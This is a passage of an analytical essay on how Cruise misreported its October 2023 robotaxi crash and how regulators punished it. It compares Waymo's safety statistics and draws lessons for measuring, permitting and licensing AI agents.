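Cruise had a playbook that set out roles and phases for responding to its most serious incidents. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive". Instead, over 200 people passed through an online "war room", and Quinn Emanuel found that no single person or team took charge of telling regulators the facts. Cruise's leaders focused on correcting early news reports that blamed its car for the whole accident. Their correction was accurate about the Nissan's role, but staff kept telling reporters that Cruise's car had stopped immediately after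 the impact, hours after colleagues had found that it hadn't. Cruise then disbanded its crisis team within a day.

Useful evidence also reached the leaders late or not at all. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28, when the system finished processing the rest of the car's data.

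Cruise filed its first written report to NHTSA about 17 hours after the crash and 11 hours after the engineer's message. The report left out the dragging, which the paralegal who drafted it did not know about and none of the reviewers raised. A week later the paralegal had the authority to decide alone that the ten-day report needed no changes. The five-day deadline introduced in 2025 gives companies more time to establish the facts, but Cruise already had the facts. It needed a rule requiring someone who had seen all the evidence to approve each report.

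### Which fault the regulators acted on

Regulators acted on both faults, but their fines punished only the reporting.

| Date | Action | Driving fault | Response fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation of Cruise's cars around pedestrians | Yes | No |
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends the deployment and driverless testing permits | Yes | Yes |
| June 2024 | CPUC settlement of $112,500 | No | Yes |
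| September 2024 | NHTSA civil penalty of $1.5 million | No | Yes |
| November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000 | No | Yes |

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for the suspension. Two concern safety on the road and two concern what Cruise did or said, including misrepresenting safety information. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, and honest briefings might have prevented it. But the DMV also wrote that cars that behaved like this posed an unreasonable risk to the public, and candour would not have reduced that risk. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first step of the permit process. The suspension had no end date and would last until Cruise showed the DMV that it had corrected the problems, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to restart its agents.

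Cruise fixed the driving fault with a recall in November 2023. For driverless cars, a recall can mean a software update instead of a trip to a garage. Cruise said a car running the new version would have stayed still after the October impact.

The CPUC charged Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days that it withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reports. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise also had to add missing details to four earlier crash reports. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that the company had to submit regular reports and meet with NHTSA every quarter.

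The criminal case complicates Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a settlement in which Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two may be compatible, since Cruise says Quinn Emanuel's conclusion was about the spoken briefings, while the charge concerned the written report. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Its report is most convincing where it relies on messages and notes from the time, and less convincing about what people intended.

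The three fines came to about $2.1 million, which is little for a company owned by GM. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driving in every city and cut 24% of its staff, and its chief executive left. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Withdrawing a permit is a much stronger sanction than the $1 million fine that SB 53 allows for each violation, and the DMV could do it immediately, before any court had decided who was at fault.

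### Waymo and the human comparison

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operates under the same California permits. It also came under scrutiny after crashes, but it kept operating and has since expanded to more cities and onto freeways. It publishes criteria for deciding when a new version is ready, along with comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers.

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers takes an enormous number of miles. Suppose a company's cars have 3 crashes with serious injuries in 50 million miles, where human drivers would be expected to have 10. The best estimate is a 70% reduction, but with so few crashes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 94%. Minor crashes are more common and so give a narrower interval, but they are weaker evidence of the harm people care about most.

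The choice of human baseline can matter as much as the number of miles. If human drivers on those streets, at those hours, would have had 6 serious crashes instead of 10, the driverless cars' 3 crashes would be a reduction of only 50%, and the interval would include an increase of 46%. A fair baseline has to match the roads where the cars drive, since a mile on a freeway has different risks from a mile in a city centre. It also has to count crashes the same way. Companies must report even minor property damage, while many human drivers never report a scraped bumper, so an uncorrected comparison of minor crashes would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

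Cars with a good crash record can still drive dangerously. In December 2025 Waymo filed a software recall with NHTSA because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which drivers must not do while children are getting on or off. Passing a bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash figures or trigger the federal duty to report crashes. The recall shows that monitoring cars in service can catch a fault that the deployment gate missed, but only if the monitoring covers more than crashes. California's new notices for traffic violations could provide some of that data from outside the company.

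To confirm the repair, a company would have to count encounters with stopped school buses rather than total miles, because most miles involve no school bus.

### What carries over to agents

It is hard to choose a unit equivalent to the mile for AI agents because, unlike a taxi, an agent may do several different jobs in a day, such as answering a customer, changing a database and writing code. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 999,000 only read files and 1,000 delete them, and one deletion destroys important data. Its failure rate is one in a million if measured per action, or one in a thousand if measured per deletion. The first rate looks excellent but the second would alarm customers, so a developer should publish a separate rate for each kind of consequential action.

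Comparing AI agents with humans is also harder. Police and insurers have counted car crashes for decades, but few companies record how often their employees delete the wrong file. An operator could create a baseline by giving staff and agents the same tasks with the same permissions, provided the tasks resembled real work.

The permit sequence is easier to copy. An operator can supervise an agent first, then let it act alone on test systems, and only then let it work unattended for customers. A safety driver is an imperfect model for the first stage, because people who approve an agent's actions one by one soon stop reading them. Operators can also limit an agent's tools and data, much as the DMV can limit where and when a fleet may drive.

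Unlike a company judging its own deployment gates, an outside licensor does not lose revenue when it refuses approval. But it needs independent sources of information. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, and city officials had seen the full video because their connection happened to work. A licensor of AI agents that relied only on the developer's reports might never learn of a similar incident.

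The strongest objection to licensing agents this way is speed. California took a year to revise its rules for cars, while developers release new models every few weeks and operators may change a prompt in minutes. If an outside body had to approve every change, releases would become larger, less frequent and riskier, as DORA found under slow review boards. A workable licence would probably cover one kind of task, such as refunds of up to $50. The operator would have to test the agent again after any change to the model or its instructions, but could automate those tests. The licensor would step in only when the results or complaints crossed a preset limit.
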